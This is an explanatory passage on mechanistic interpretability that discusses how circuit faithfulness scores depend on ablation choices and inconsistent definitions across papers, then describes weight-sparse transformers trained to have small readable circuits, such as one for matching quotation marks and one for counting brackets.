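Faithfulness scores, including the 87% figure, also depend on how researchers remove parts of the model. If a head outputs 5 on every sentence, replacing its output with the average changes nothing, but replacing it with 0 could disrupt later heads that rely on the 5. The choice of sentences to average over matters too. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would still have contained the information that one name appeared twice. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Miller and colleagues later found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to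 such choices, even ones that seem insignificant.

It is also hard to compare scores between papers, because researchers use the same words for different measures:

| | Faithfulness | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The circuit performs about as well as the model | The circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts |
| Arora and colleagues | The share of performance left when only the circuit works normally (ideally 1) | The share of performance left when the circuit is removed (ideally 0) |
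| Ameisen and colleagues | The substitute and the original respond alike to a disturbance | The share of input, weighted by importance, that does not come from error nodes |

Only the measure that Ameisen and colleagues call faithfulness directly compares the internal responses of two mechanisms. A circuit can score well on the other measures and still be wrong about some of the steps. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads. By their measure, it was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the score was no reason to include those heads, which later needed reinterpreting.

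### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models to be readable from the start, rather than building a readable substitute for an existing model. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

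One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit works like this:

1. One neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
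3. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It meets several requirements that the Dallas diagram only partly meets or fails. The phenomenon is a task rather than a single answer. The nodes are parts of the model itself, and each edge is one of the model's weights, which stay the same on every prompt. The diagram includes the attention step, so it has no hidden gap there. Gao and colleagues also replaced everything outside their circuits with averages and showed that the circuits could still do the tasks. When they removed only the circuits, the models did much worse. These results are better evidence that the drawn parts are enough and that the omissions don't matter, though Gao and colleagues accept that averaging is an imperfect test.

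Another circuit led to a surprising prediction. The correct way to close a list in Python depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. In a simplified version, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket among 10 gives 0.1. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

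Sparse models could therefore serve interpretability researchers somewhat as the squid's giant axon served biologists, as a convenient case that they have to check against others. Gao and colleagues began this check by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's activity for a double quotation mark to resemble its activity for a single one, then used a bridge to transfer the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

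The approach has worked only on a small scale so far. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Some nodes also do jobs outside the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides evidence that people can interpret many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they cannot do in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Even if they did, the circuits for complex behaviour could be too large for anyone to follow.
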